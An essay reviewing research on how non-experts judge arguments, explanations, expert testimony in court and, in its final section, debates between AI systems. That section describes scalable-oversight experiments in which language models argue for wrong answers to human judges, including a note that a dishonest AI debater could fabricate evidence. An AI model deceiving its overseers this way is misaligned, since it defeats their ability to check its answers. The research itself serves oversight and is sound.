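Mercier sees a basic asymmetry between producing and evaluating arguments, and holds that discussion leads to better results when evaluation plays a larger part in it. Results on the Linda problem fit this asymmetry, since far more people could recognise the argument than could find it. Selden and Selden see the two skills as closely linked in mathematics, because writing a proof requires repeatedly checking it, and checking a proof often requires filling in missing parts.

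Goldstein, Crowell and Kuhn (2009) found that gains in producing arguments brought only modest gains in evaluating them. Teaching people to argue may therefore not do much to make them good judges of argument. This doesn't contradict the puzzle experiments, which compared finding an argument with recognising the same argument and didn't test the effects of training.

### From two steps to two hundred

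Claidière and colleagues suggest that a correct argument works by leading people through a series of steps that each seem obvious. The Linda argument has only two cases to consider, and in one of the follow-up experiments, about half of the people who had given the usual wrong answer accepted it. If 70% of people could follow each case, 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, would follow both. Fewer than 3% would follow an argument with ten steps of the same difficulty. The share would actually fall more slowly, because someone who can follow one step is more likely to follow the next, but most listeners would still have to reject a long argument or take some of it on trust.

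The puzzles also supply all their premises. When people dispute a premise, they can reject a good argument even if they follow its logic. Trouche and colleagues excluded one of the Neuchâtel groups from their analysis because it rejected the right answer, which one member had found. The group had followed the logic but argued that a widow or someone in a civil partnership might count as neither married nor unmarried. Its members could decide for themselves what "married" meant, but a listener who doubts a premise about a drug trial can't resolve the doubt that way.

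The participants in these discussions also had no reason to mislead one another. According to *Reasoning and Argumentation* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, group discussion seems to help when people disagree but have common incentives. A salesman and a customer, for example, do not have common incentives. The wrong arguments in the experiments came from people who believed them, and most participants had already thought of the same argument. An advocate, by contrast, could try out many wrong arguments and use the one listeners found hardest to fault.

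None of these experiments used proofs written by AI systems, which would probably be harder to judge. The undergraduates in Selden and Selden's study paid attention to notation and calculation, and a language model can produce both fluently even when the argument is invalid. Flawed student proofs, by contrast, often look clumsy. To find out whether readers can judge AI-written proofs, researchers would need to give them equally polished correct and flawed proofs of the same theorem and compare how often they accept each kind.

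## Experiments on how laypeople judge explanations

When a doctor explains why a treatment works, the patient usually can't check each step of the explanation the way she could check a short proof. She may have to go by how satisfying it sounds. To find out what makes explanations satisfying, psychologists change one feature at a time and ask people to rate the result. A few experiments also vary the quality of the explanation, so they measure how well people tell good explanations from bad ones as well as how persuasive people find them.

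### Irrelevant neuroscience

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, asked people to rate explanations of 18 psychological findings on a scale from −3 to 3. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. It came with one of four explanations, roughly as follows:

| | Good explanation | Bad explanation |
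|---|---|---|
| Without neuroscience | People find it hard to switch to someone else's point of view. | People make more mistakes when they judge what others know. |
| With neuroscience | Brain scans point to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. People find it hard to switch to someone else's point of view. | Brain scans point to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. People make more mistakes when they judge what others know. |

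The good explanation gives a reason for the mistake, while the bad one only restates it. The sentence about the brain improves neither, because some part of the brain must be active when people judge what others know, and naming that part doesn't explain why they get it wrong.

The experiment included good explanations as well as bad ones, so it could measure how much more satisfying people find the good ones and whether adding neuroscience changes that gap. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, summarise the results for 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. Among novices and students, neuroscience raised the ratings of the bad explanations, which narrowed the gap. Among experts, it did not raise those ratings,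 and they found good explanations less satisfying when they contained neuroscience.

Väth and colleagues then repeated the experiment in two forms. Over more than a decade, 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. Without neuroscience, the good explanation averaged 0.83 and the bad one −0.04. With neuroscience, they averaged 0.28 and 0.07. The gap shrank from 0.87 to 0.21, mainly because the students rated the good explanation lower when it included neuroscience. They judged explanations of only one finding, and the results varied a lot from year to year.

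The other form was an online experiment with 430 people and all 18 findings. Adding neuroscience again raised ratings, mostly among people with less expertise. But Väth and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the gap between ratings of good and bad explanations. The effect on persuasiveness has therefore replicated better than the effect on people's ability to tell good explanations from bad ones.

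Good explanations were rated 0.89 on average and bad ones 0.20, so the gap was small to begin with. In the statistical model, a good explanation had about twice the odds of scoring above any given point on the scale. If half of the bad explanations scored above some point, about two thirds of the good ones would, so a score above that point has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. The ratio for the argument about Linda was about 11, though that was from a very different task. Even some neuroscientists gave 2 or 3 points to explanations that merely repeated the finding.

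In a 2024 meta-analysis cited by Väth and colleagues, Bennett and McLaughlin pooled 60 experiments with 13,800 participants and found that neuroscience had a mild effect on laypeople's ratings. The effect was stronger when people rated their own satisfaction than when they judged how convincing something was or gave a verdict as mock jurors.

The evidence that pictures of brains make explanations more convincing is weaker than the evidence that sentences about brains do. An early experiment suggested that a brain scan beside a news article made the article's reasoning seem better, but a series of replications with nearly 2,000 people put the effect close to zero. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) concluded that attempts to replicate both effects had largely failed. Given the later meta-analysis, that conclusion is too pessimistic about the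 effect of sentences.

Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found that people preferred explanations with irrelevant reductive detail in several sciences, not just neuroscience. Reductive detail describes smaller parts or more basic processes. For example, people might prefer a biology explanation that mentions chemistry, even when the chemistry explains nothing. Participants who knew more science were better at telling good explanations from bad.

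All these bad explanations were circular, which makes them easier to reject than many false ones. A superior reasoner who wanted to mislead someone would name a specific, plausible but false cause, and the listener couldn't detect the error by checking for circularity.

### An equation that means nothing

The mathematician Kimmo Eriksson suspected that social scientists were too easily impressed by mathematics. In *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012), 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees rated the research in two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One abstract was about how foragers share food and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications. Eriksson added a sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times to one of the abstracts, picked at random. The sentence presented an equation as a mathematical model of "sequential effects", which neither abstract mentioned.

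The added sentence raised ratings by 4.7 points on average, a small effect compared with the standard deviation of 21. The 84 people with degrees in the humanities or social science rated the altered abstract 6.6 points higher, and the 31 with degrees in a mixed group of fields that included education rated it 13.9 points higher. The 69 people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated it 1.3 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who had read over 100 papers were affected at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100.

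Someone who can't read an equation might still reason that a researcher who can build a mathematical model is probably competent. That is sensible if good research contains equations more often than bad research does. But anyone can paste in an equation, so equations can stop being a useful sign of competence. Eriksson ran a single experiment with two sound abstracts, so it shows what impresses people but not how well they tell good research from bad.

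### One disease or two

Simplicity is a more defensible reason for liking an explanation. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to diagnose Treda, an alien with sore minttels and purple spots who lives on a planet of 750 aliens. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, while Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels and a Humel infection only the spots. When students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% preferred Tritchet's syndrome to the combination of Morad's disease and a Humel infection.

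That is a good choice if the diseases are equally rare. Suppose each affects 50 of the 750 aliens. If Morad's and Humel occur independently, about 50 × 50/750, or 3.3 aliens, will have both, so Tritchet's is 15 times as likely to be the answer.

In the next experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how common each disease was, and varied the numbers. In the version that most favored the two-disease explanation, 50 of 750 aliens had Tritchet's, while 610 and 620 had the other two diseases. About 504 aliens (610 × 620/750) would then have both, so the pair was ten times as likely as the single disease. Even so, 39% of the students given these numbers found the single disease a more satisfying explanation.

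The students responded to the numbers, but as a group they behaved as if the simple explanation, a single disease, had started out about four times as likely as the pair. When the pair was actually twice as likely, this preference implies odds of 4 × 1/2, or 2 to 1, for the single disease. That is a probability of 67%, and 67% of the students chose it. The group split evenly only when the pair was about four times as likely.

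Most of the students could do the arithmetic, since 69% solved a separate problem that required it, but many apparently didn't think to use it here. Lombrozo therefore did the multiplication for another group. In a version where the pair of diseases was 1.5 times as likely as the single disease, 61% of the students who saw only the separate frequencies had chosen the single disease. Among those who were also told that about 73 aliens had both diseases, only 17% did. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, without giving that number, reduced the figure to 46%, a drop that could be chance. Novices thus give up their preference for simplicity quite easily when somebody gives them the right number.

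People who have settled on a simple explanation may also misremember the evidence. In another experiment, 108 students saw the aliens' test results on a screen instead of reading totals. When the pair of diseases was twice as likely as the single disease, students who still chose the single disease estimated that 19% of aliens had it, while the other students estimated 8%. The true figure was about 7%. The students who chose the single disease did not similarly overestimate the other two diseases, so Lombrozo thinks their choice distorted their estimate, rather than the reverse.

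Later work suggests that the preference for simple explanations is less general. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports that 544 adults strongly preferred one cause to two when there were two separate effects to explain, as in Treda's case. The preference was modest when two causes had to act together to produce one effect, and it reversed in a third arrangement. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, suggest that this is because people take simplicity as a sign that an explanation is probable in advance, which it usually is, and complexity as a sign that it fits the data better, which it often does. The salesman who invents a change of strategy to explain a fund's record is relying on people to take complexity as a sign of fit.

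Other preferences are harder to defend. According to *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people like explanations that are longer, add an empty label, or give natural events a purpose. Molière mocked the empty label with a doctor who explains that opium makes people sleepy because it has a "dormitive virtue".

### Overrating one's own understanding

A listener may also misjudge whether she has understood an explanation at all. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named one form of this mistake the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method:

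1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them and rated their understanding again.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves once more.

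People rated their own understanding lower after they had tried to write the explanation. The first group consisted of only 16 graduate students at Yale, but later researchers have found the same in children and in experts. People overestimate their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Someone who can't remember a capital city notices at once, but she may use a zipper for years without noticing that she doesn't know how the slider joins the teeth.

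Some of the fall may come from the wording of the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that a person who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it, not how short-range radio works. People may at first rate their ability to use a device and realise only later that the experimenter meant the mechanism. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, show that explaining an unrelated thing also exposes the illusion, so writing an explanation seems to make people more modest in general as well as revealing a particular gap.

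These experiments mostly concern things people think they already understand, not explanations they have just heard, so they support Nguyen's worry about false clarity only indirectly. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* conjectures that the illusion could grow when people trust a source's authority, because they may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. A novice can guard against the illusion, much as a reader of a proof can, by trying to write out the explanation without looking at it. Even if she succeeds, the explanation could be false. Eighteenth-century chemists could explain very well how burning wood released phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist.

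### Texts that are easy to read

*Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer et al., 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which laypeople read arguments for medical claims. Half of the texts were full of technical terms, and the other half replaced those terms with everyday words. Readers of the easier texts agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their own judgement, and felt less need to consult an expert. Researchers call this the easiness effect.

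Readers may not have been wrong to agree more, since someone who can follow an argument has a reason to believe its conclusion that someone confused by the vocabulary lacks. Their loss of interest in experts is more worrying. Translating the terms did not reveal which evidence the text left out or how a specialist would have objected to it. Readers of either version need an expert for that.

Real journalism seems to have a similar effect. The British Psychological Society describes another experiment by Scharrer, Rupieper, Stadtler and Bromme, in which people read articles about a claim a friend had asked about. Some articles came from a medical site for professionals and others from the popular press, such as the tabloid *Bild*. Readers rated both kinds as credible, but they agreed more with claims from the popular articles and were less likely to say they needed an expert. Times Higher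 Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* quotes the researchers' suggestion that simplified accounts may give the impression of "a fairly complete picture". Real articles differ in more than difficulty, so this experiment can't show that simpler language alone caused the difference.

The evidence since then is mixed. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025) lists several studies that found the effect. But *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* varied the amount of jargon in a text for 1,192 people and could not reproduce the harmful effects. Avoiding jargon only made the author seem more honest and well-meaning. In Scharrer's 2021 experiment, easy texts made readers rely more on their own judgement only if the claim fitted what they already believed. Reading a claim they disbelieved seems to have reminded them of their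 limits, as reading a difficult text did.

These results appear to conflict with the neuroscience studies, where jargon raised readers' satisfaction instead of lowering their agreement, possibly because those studies added only one sentence of neuroscience to a plainly worded explanation, so readers could still follow the rest. Scharrer's difficult texts used technical terms throughout. If so, the most persuasive text would be easy to follow and look scientific. Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues, in *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, varied both features for 1,467 readers and found that a scientific style increased trust more than easiness did. Neither feature is strong evidence that a claim is true, because an author can present a false claim with both.

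### The Dr Fox lecture

In 1973, before any of these studies, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly published the best-known demonstration that an audience can enjoy nonsense. They hired an actor and coached him to mix jokes with double talk, invented words and contradictions. They then introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and had him lecture on game theory in medical education. Eleven psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers heard him in person, and 44 other professionals and educators watched a recording. Most of their questionnaire answers were favourable, none of them detected the hoax, and one claimed to have read Dr Fox's publications.

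Critics of the 1973 study pointed out that nobody had heard a sound lecture for comparison, so it can't show whether the audience would have liked one better. None of the listeners were experts in game theory, and they could find the lecturer interesting without believing he was right. In 2014 Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original film to new groups of students. These students also gave high ratings, but when asked directly, they did not think they had learned much. The label "educational seduction", which the 1973 study made famous, is therefore too strong.

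Ware and Reed Williams had meanwhile improved the design by varying both how lively a lecture was and how much it covered. In a 1982 reanalysis of such experiments, Herbert Marsh and Ware found that incentives affected how students rated lecturers. When students knew beforehand that a good test score would earn them a reward, lively delivery mainly raised their ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm, while fuller content raised their ratings of his knowledge. These students had a reason to listen closely and could follow the material.

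### Two routes to persuasion

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo built their elaboration likelihood model around this combination of motive and ability. People who are willing and able to scrutinise an argument take the central route, and the argument's quality determines how much it persuades them. People who lack the motive or the ability take the peripheral route and rely more on cues, such as the speaker's reputation or the number of points made. The two routes are ends of a scale, and most listeners fall somewhere between them.

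In a 1981 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman, students heard a proposal for a compulsory final exam. Some believed it would start the next year and affect them, while others believed it would start in ten years. The quality of the arguments influenced the first group more, and the expertise of the source influenced the second group more.

A novice mainly lacks ability, however, so an earlier experiment by Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock fits her case better. Students listened to arguments about tuition fees while recording where an X flashed on a screen. As the task became more distracting, strong arguments convinced them less and weak arguments convinced them more. Distraction therefore made them less sensitive to the quality of the arguments, and the theory predicts the same for a listener who lacks the knowledge to assess what she hears. It would also lead one to expect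 Eriksson's finding that only readers without scientific training gave extra credit for the equation.

Petty and Cacioppo count an argument as "strong" if it produces mostly favourable thoughts in people who consider it carefully, so a fallacy that ordinary people can't detect would count as strong. The experiments therefore show that careful and careless listeners respond to different things, but not that careful listeners come closer to the truth.

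Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson also object that the cues in these experiments were short and simple, while the arguments were long. When they made the information about a speaker's expertise long and complicated, people relied on it mainly if they were motivated and able to process it. If that is right, a novice who gives up on the argument and turns to the speaker's credentials may find those too hard to assess as well.

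Most of the studies of explanations had people read a few sentences on subjects they had no stake in, and Eriksson paid participants 50 cents for about five minutes' work. By Petty and Cacioppo's account, people with a serious decision to make should attend more to the argument and less to its superficial features. But having a stake doesn't always make people more accurate. Scurich and Shniderman found that readers judged the same neuroscience study sound when its outcome suited their beliefs and poor when it didn't. A patient choosing between an operation and a drug will also care more than an online volunteer does, but caring more won't enable her to judge whether her doctor has named the real cause.

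## Judges and jurors who must choose between opposing experts

Jurors usually have to reach a verdict even when they can't tell which expert is right. In American lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, experts have disagreed about whether it caused the plaintiffs' cancers. Hans (2025) reports in *Juries Judging Science* that some juries have found for the plaintiffs and others for Roundup's maker, Monsanto. She also quotes Learned Hand, later a famous judge, who asked in 1901 how jurors could choose between two experts when a trial needs experts only because jurors are "incompetent for such a task".

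### The judge as gatekeeper

Before American jurors hear a disputed expert, a judge decides whether to admit the testimony. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), which concerned an early lie detector, a federal appeals court held that a scientific technique must be generally accepted in its field. A judge can apply this test by finding out what specialists think, without assessing the science herself. She still has to decide which specialists count, the difficulty Ritola raised with his poll of astrologers.

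The US Supreme Court gave federal judges a harder task in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). According to a summary by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, general acceptance is now only one factor. Judges should also consider whether the theory can be or has been tested, whether it has passed peer review, how often the technique gives wrong results, and what standards control its use. Their focus must be "solely on principles and methodology, not on the conclusions that they generate". Some states have adopted *Daubert* for their own courts, and others have kept the general acceptance test from *Frye*.

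Suppose an examiner plans to testify that a hair from a crime scene matches the defendant's. Under *Frye*, the judge asks whether forensic scientists accept hair comparison. Under *Daubert*, she also asks what result would show that the method doesn't work, and how often examiners declare a match between hairs from different people. This error rate matters because it determines the denominator of the likelihood ratio, the part novices find hardest to estimate. If nobody has measured it, she has to decide how much that counts against the method.

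Few judges have the training to choose between opposing experts. Hans cites a finding that only about 7% of federal judges had majored in science or technology. In *Asking the gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) interviewed a stratified random sample of 400 state judges about the *Daubert* criteria. Only about one in twenty clearly understood falsifiability (the idea that some possible observation would count against a theory), and about as few clearly understood error rate.

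Explaining a term to an interviewer is harder than using it, so a judge might fail this test and still notice a bad study. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* describes a 2000 study by Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff that examined whether the quality of research affected judges' decisions to admit testimony based on it. The judges read about testimony that a social psychologist planned to give in a workplace case, and they had difficulty identifying the flawed research.

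Lawyers took *Daubert* seriously. Raloff, in *Science News*, reports that challenges to experts in federal civil cases rose from about 20 a year in the early 1980s to nearly 150 a year in the late 1990s, while the number of cases rose by only 30%. Judges also became less likely to admit expert evidence, but this doesn't show that they excluded the right testimony. Studies of published opinions suggest that judges still relied more on general acceptance than on the newer criteria, as one would expect if they found it easier to defer than to assess a method.

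### Which flaws jurors notice

Some bad research therefore reaches jurors. In *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010), 223 adults eligible for jury service read about a simulated child sexual abuse case in which the defence expert described his own study of witness memory. His study either was sound or had one of three flaws: it lacked a control group, some other difference between the groups could explain its result, or the experimenter could have biased it. Only the missing control group lowered people's ratings of the evidence.

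A missing control group may be the easiest of these flaws to spot, because the reader only has to ask what the researcher compared the result with. Even so, Hans cites a survey in which only 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group. The reader has to imagine a specific alternative explanation to spot the other flaws, which takes more knowledge of how studies go wrong.

Jurors who can't follow the science may turn to the speaker. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 people a video of a trial about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs had caused a worker's cancer. The worker's expert gave the same information either in everyday words, such as "liver disease", or in terms such as "hepatomegalocytosis". He had either outstanding credentials or more modest ones. The share of mock jurors who found for the worker was as follows:

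| | Outstanding credentials | Modest credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Complex testimony | 91% | 64% |
| Simple testimony | 64% | 83% |

Cooper and colleagues conclude that credentials swayed jurors only when the testimony was complex. They report a statistically significant difference for complex testimony (top row) but not for simpler testimony (bottom row). However, the groups in the top row had only 12 and 16 members, so the difference amounts to three or four votes and could well be due to chance. The jurors' estimates of the probability that PCBs had caused the cancer support the conclusion better. With complex testimony, these averaged 96% when the expert had outstanding credentials and 49% when the credentials were modest.

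It is reasonable to use credentials when one can't assess an argument, and Goldman lists them among his sources of evidence. But the company's expert always had outstanding credentials, so when the opposing expert was equally distinguished, their credentials should have cancelled out. Yet that was when jurors were 96% sure. The impressive language may have added to the effect, as irrelevant neuroscience can make explanations more convincing. Because the two versions of the testimony had the same content, the experiment can't show whether jurors who relied on credentials were more often wrong.

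### Discerning or merely suspicious

In *Daubert* the Supreme Court expressed confidence that cross-examination and opposing evidence would expose weak testimony that got past the judge. Goldman hopes debate can do something similar. Both require listeners to be sensitive to the quality of what they hear, and it is easy to mistake general scepticism for that sensitivity.

Suppose jurors accept 60% of sound expert testimony and 50% of flawed testimony, a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Hearing an opposing expert could make them more sceptical of all testimony, so that they accept 36% of the sound and 30% of the flawed. The ratio would still be 1.2. It could instead make them more discerning, so that they still accept 60% of the sound testimony but only 20% of the flawed, which would raise the ratio to 3. If half the testimony is sound, jurors judge 55% of it correctly without the opposing expert,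 53% if they become more sceptical, and 70% if they become more discerning. In an experiment that used only flawed testimony, both changes would look like improvements.

In an experiment published in 2008, Lora Levett and Kovera had members of the public read a trial transcript in which the defence expert's research was either sound or flawed. The transcript included either no opposing expert, a prosecution expert who gave standard testimony, or one who addressed the defence expert's methods. Readers saw some difference between the sound and flawed research. But an opposing expert made them more sceptical of all expert testimony and more likely to convict, regardless of whether the defence expert's research was sound or whether the opponent addressed his methods.

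This is a problem for Goldman's novice, who was supposed to learn something from the content of the exchange. These readers apparently responded to the fact that the experts disagreed. That is reasonable for someone who can't tell who is right, but it doesn't help a patient choose between an operation and a drug. In court it favours one side, because the party with the burden of proof usually loses if jurors disbelieve everyone. In this case the defence was relying on the expert, so the doubt hurt the defendant.

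Hans contrasts this result with two newer ones. In 2021 Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett found that a defence expert could neutralise fingerprint evidence by saying that the print was too poor to judge or that it excluded the defendant. An expert who discussed methods and error rates had less effect. In 2024 Garrett and two colleagues found that an expert who described research on the limits of firearms examination reduced the influence of the prosecution's examiner. These results show that a rebuttal can sway jurors. Researchers would also have to check that it lowers jurors' trust in a sound fingerprint match less than in a poor one to show that it makes them more discerning. The greater effect of a flat contradiction is also worrying, because it gives a novice less reason to doubt the evidence than a discussion of error rates does.

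### When cross-examination hits the target

*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) provides the best evidence that jurors can become more sensitive. The study put 192 students on 32 juries of six and used the PCB case again. One expert described a sound study of rats. The other described a study that had no control group, gave the rats PCBs in an unrealistic way and had not passed peer review. Each side had the sound study in half of the trials, and the experts' credentials were about equal. Lawyers always questioned both experts about their credentials and fees, and in half of the trials a lawyer also exposed the flaws in the weaker study.

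The students rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6 before and after they deliberated:

| Cross-examination | Stronger expert, before → after | Weaker expert, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials and fees only | 4.64 → 4.76 | 4.88 → 4.36 |
| Also flaws in the weaker study | 4.52 → 5.07 | 4.45 → 3.52 |

When the lawyer had exposed the flaws, deliberation widened the gap between the experts from 0.07 to 1.55 points. Trust in the stronger expert rose while trust in the weaker one fell, so general scepticism can't explain the wider gap. When the questions covered only credentials and fees, the gap after deliberation was just 0.40 points.

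Even so, only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that matched the stronger study. The rest agreed on the other verdict or ran out of time. The lawyers attacked only the weaker expert's research, so jurors could have done well by distrusting whichever expert was criticised more. A real lawyer would look for something to criticise even in a sound study, and this experiment doesn't show whether jurors would see through such criticism.

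Lawyers may also fail to find the flaws that matter. In *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert’s Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys’ and Jurors’ Judgments*, Austin found that 95 attorneys rated an unreliable test lower than a reliable one but did not write questions that would have exposed the problem to a jury. The results for jurors are also mixed. In a 1999 experiment by Kovera and colleagues, cross-examination did not make students more sensitive to the quality of research. Austin and Kovera (2015) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Cross-examination educates jurors about missing control groups in scientific evidence*, but a missing control group is the flaw that jurors already seem best at noticing.

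Courts could also make the experts themselves easier to judge. *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* tested experts who form their opinion without knowing which side has asked for it. In the study, 275 people saw a staged malpractice trial in which the doctor had in fact been negligent. Without a blinded expert, 46% found negligence. A blinded expert for the plaintiff doubled the odds of that finding and one for the defence halved them, which would move the figure to about 63% or 30%. Novices can understand independence, but here it also made them more likely to side with the expert who was wrong. A lawyer could also consult five blinded experts and call only the one who agreed with her, so jurors would need to know about the other four.

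### The case for juries

Studies of real trials are more encouraging. In research published in 1966, Kalven and Zeisel asked judges in jury trials what verdict they would have given, and the judges agreed with the jury in 78% of both criminal and civil cases. Later studies also found substantial agreement. Hans points out that judges and juries disagree about equally often in simple and complex trials. If juries went wrong because they couldn't follow the evidence, we would expect more disagreement in complex trials.

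If judge and jury were each right with the same probability p, and their mistakes were independent, they would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 78% would then mean that each was right about 87% of the time. But they hear the same witnesses, and most judges are novices in science too. A confident expert could mislead both, so that they agreed on the wrong verdict. This could happen more often in complex cases without raising the rate of disagreement. The 78% figure therefore suggests that replacing juries with judges would change little, but it is weaker evidence that either is right.

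Shari Seidman Diamond and colleagues studied 50 civil juries in Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses. Of the 257 questions jurors asked experts, a third were about causes and only 5.8% were about credentials or experience. In the recorded deliberations, the jurors who seemed to understand the evidence best helped the others and tended to be the most influential, much as in the group experiments with logic puzzles. In a mock trial about DNA evidence that Hans helped run, jurors with less formal education gained the most understanding from deliberation.

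In Salerno and colleagues' study, 80% of the juries' comments about the experts were also about the substance of the testimony. But juries were somewhat more likely to reach the right verdict when more of their comments were about things like credentials and fees, which had nothing to do with which study was better. Jurors who already favoured the stronger study seem to have become more persuasive by adding such points. This result is tentative because there were only 32 juries.

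Jurors may also not need to understand all the evidence. Richard Lempert examined 13 complex trials and judged 11 of the verdicts highly or moderately defensible. In one trial, about trade secrets, the chemistry seemed to mystify the jurors, but nearly all of them favoured sensible verdicts, because a fair decision did not require understanding it as a scientist would. Disputes between experts often include a question that a novice can answer, and a good lawyer or judge can help jurors find it.

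One of Lempert's cases shows how much jurors depend on the opposing side to fill gaps in an expert's testimony. Several workers sued over asbestosis, a lung disease, and their expert testified that it gets worse over time. The jury awarded damages as if every plaintiff would become as ill as the worst affected. The jurors understood the testimony well enough, but they made this mistake because the defence called nobody to tell them that the disease varies from person to person.

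### What mock trials leave out

Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison or lose money because of their verdict. *Juror Characteristics and Decision Making in a Developed Coercive Control Case* notes that even a realistic simulation lacks the burden of responsibility that jurors feel in a real trial. Cooper's video lasted an hour and had no cross-examination or deliberation, while a real trial may take weeks. These differences could make real jurors better or worse than mock jurors at judging experts. Real jurors have more reason to concentrate and more time to learn, but they also have more to forget and face lawyers who have spent months preparing to persuade them.

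A study's design can also produce a null result. *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* found that research quality had no effect on judgements of guilt, but warns against concluding that quality doesn't matter to verdicts. Its participants read short case summaries in which the research always favoured innocence, with no opposing evidence.

Real trials supply what the simulations lack, but researchers seldom learn which expert was right. Sometimes new evidence proves years later that a convicted person was innocent, and researchers can then check what the experts told the jury. But these cases are a poor sample for measuring sensitivity, because they include only trials in which the jury was wrong.

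## Experiments with AI debaters and advisers

Researchers who study AI debates, unlike those who study real trials, can choose questions with known answers. They recruit judges who know less than the debaters and count how often these judges reach the right answer. That count alone doesn't measure the judges' sensitivity, which also depends on how often they believe an arguer who is wrong.

### Stories the judge has not read

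Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people judge debates about science-fiction stories. Each story was about 28,000 characters long and came with a hard comprehension question and two possible answers. Two debaters read the story and each defended one answer. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine, and decided when to end the debate. General knowledge was little help with fictional stories, so nearly all judges began by giving each answer close to a 50% chance of being correct.

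For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser who had read the story, an arrangement the researchers call consultancy. He defended the right answer in about half of the sessions and the wrong one in the rest. Most of the debaters and advisers were students from New York University's debate team, and the language model GPT-4 replaced them in some sessions. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used stories from the same collection, but all their debaters and advisers were language models. The human judges chose the right answer this often:

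| Study and arguers | Debate | Single adviser | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | 84% | 74% | about 50% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | about 50% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% | 60% |

Both experiments can also measure sensitivity, because advisers were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. In the first, human advisers who defended the wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time. Overall accuracy was 74%, so if right and wrong advisers were equally common, those who defended the right answer must have convinced her about 88% of the time. Her being convinced therefore had a likelihood ratio of 88/40, or 2.2, in favor of the adviser being right. GPT-4 convinced judges 74% of the time when it was right and 13% when it was wrong, a ratio of 5.7. Being convinced was thus stronger evidence of a right answer when it came from GPT-4,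 although GPT-4 was less persuasive than the human advisers.

In debates, by contrast, greater skill seems to have helped the judges. They reached 78 correct verdicts for every 22 incorrect ones, a ratio of 3.5, when GPT-4 debated, and 84 for every 16, a ratio of 5.3, when people did. However, Michael and colleagues had only 76 to 154 sessions of each kind and found no statistically significant difference between AI and human debates. GPT-4 may also have been bad at lying because its developers had trained it to be honest.

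The judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent helps. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after sessions with a human adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the adviser. This is selective presentation, and an opponent who has read the same story can supply the missing passage. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had made poor use of the evidence.

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of skill more directly. They had a model write up to 16 versions of an argument, kept the most persuasive one, and used language models as judges. The judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers did. Khan and colleagues suggest that the advisers already argued well for right answers, so the selection mostly improved their arguments for wrong ones. In debates, where an opponent could respond, the selection helped the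 side arguing for the right answer more.

This is good evidence for Goldman's preference for debates over speeches, but the result depends on the genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which his answer was right, and the judge could not find out. A patient listening to two cardiologists has no software that marks which of their statements about her arteries are true.

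### When nothing is hidden

A judge who has not read a story may still reason as well as the debaters. If the question is why a pilot turned back, one debater can quote a sentence saying that the fuel was nearly gone, and the judge only has to read it. If the question is what a chemical reaction produces, quoting the question cannot help the judge, because she already has every fact in it. Each debater can describe a plausible sequence of steps, and she needs to know chemistry to tell which sequence would occur.

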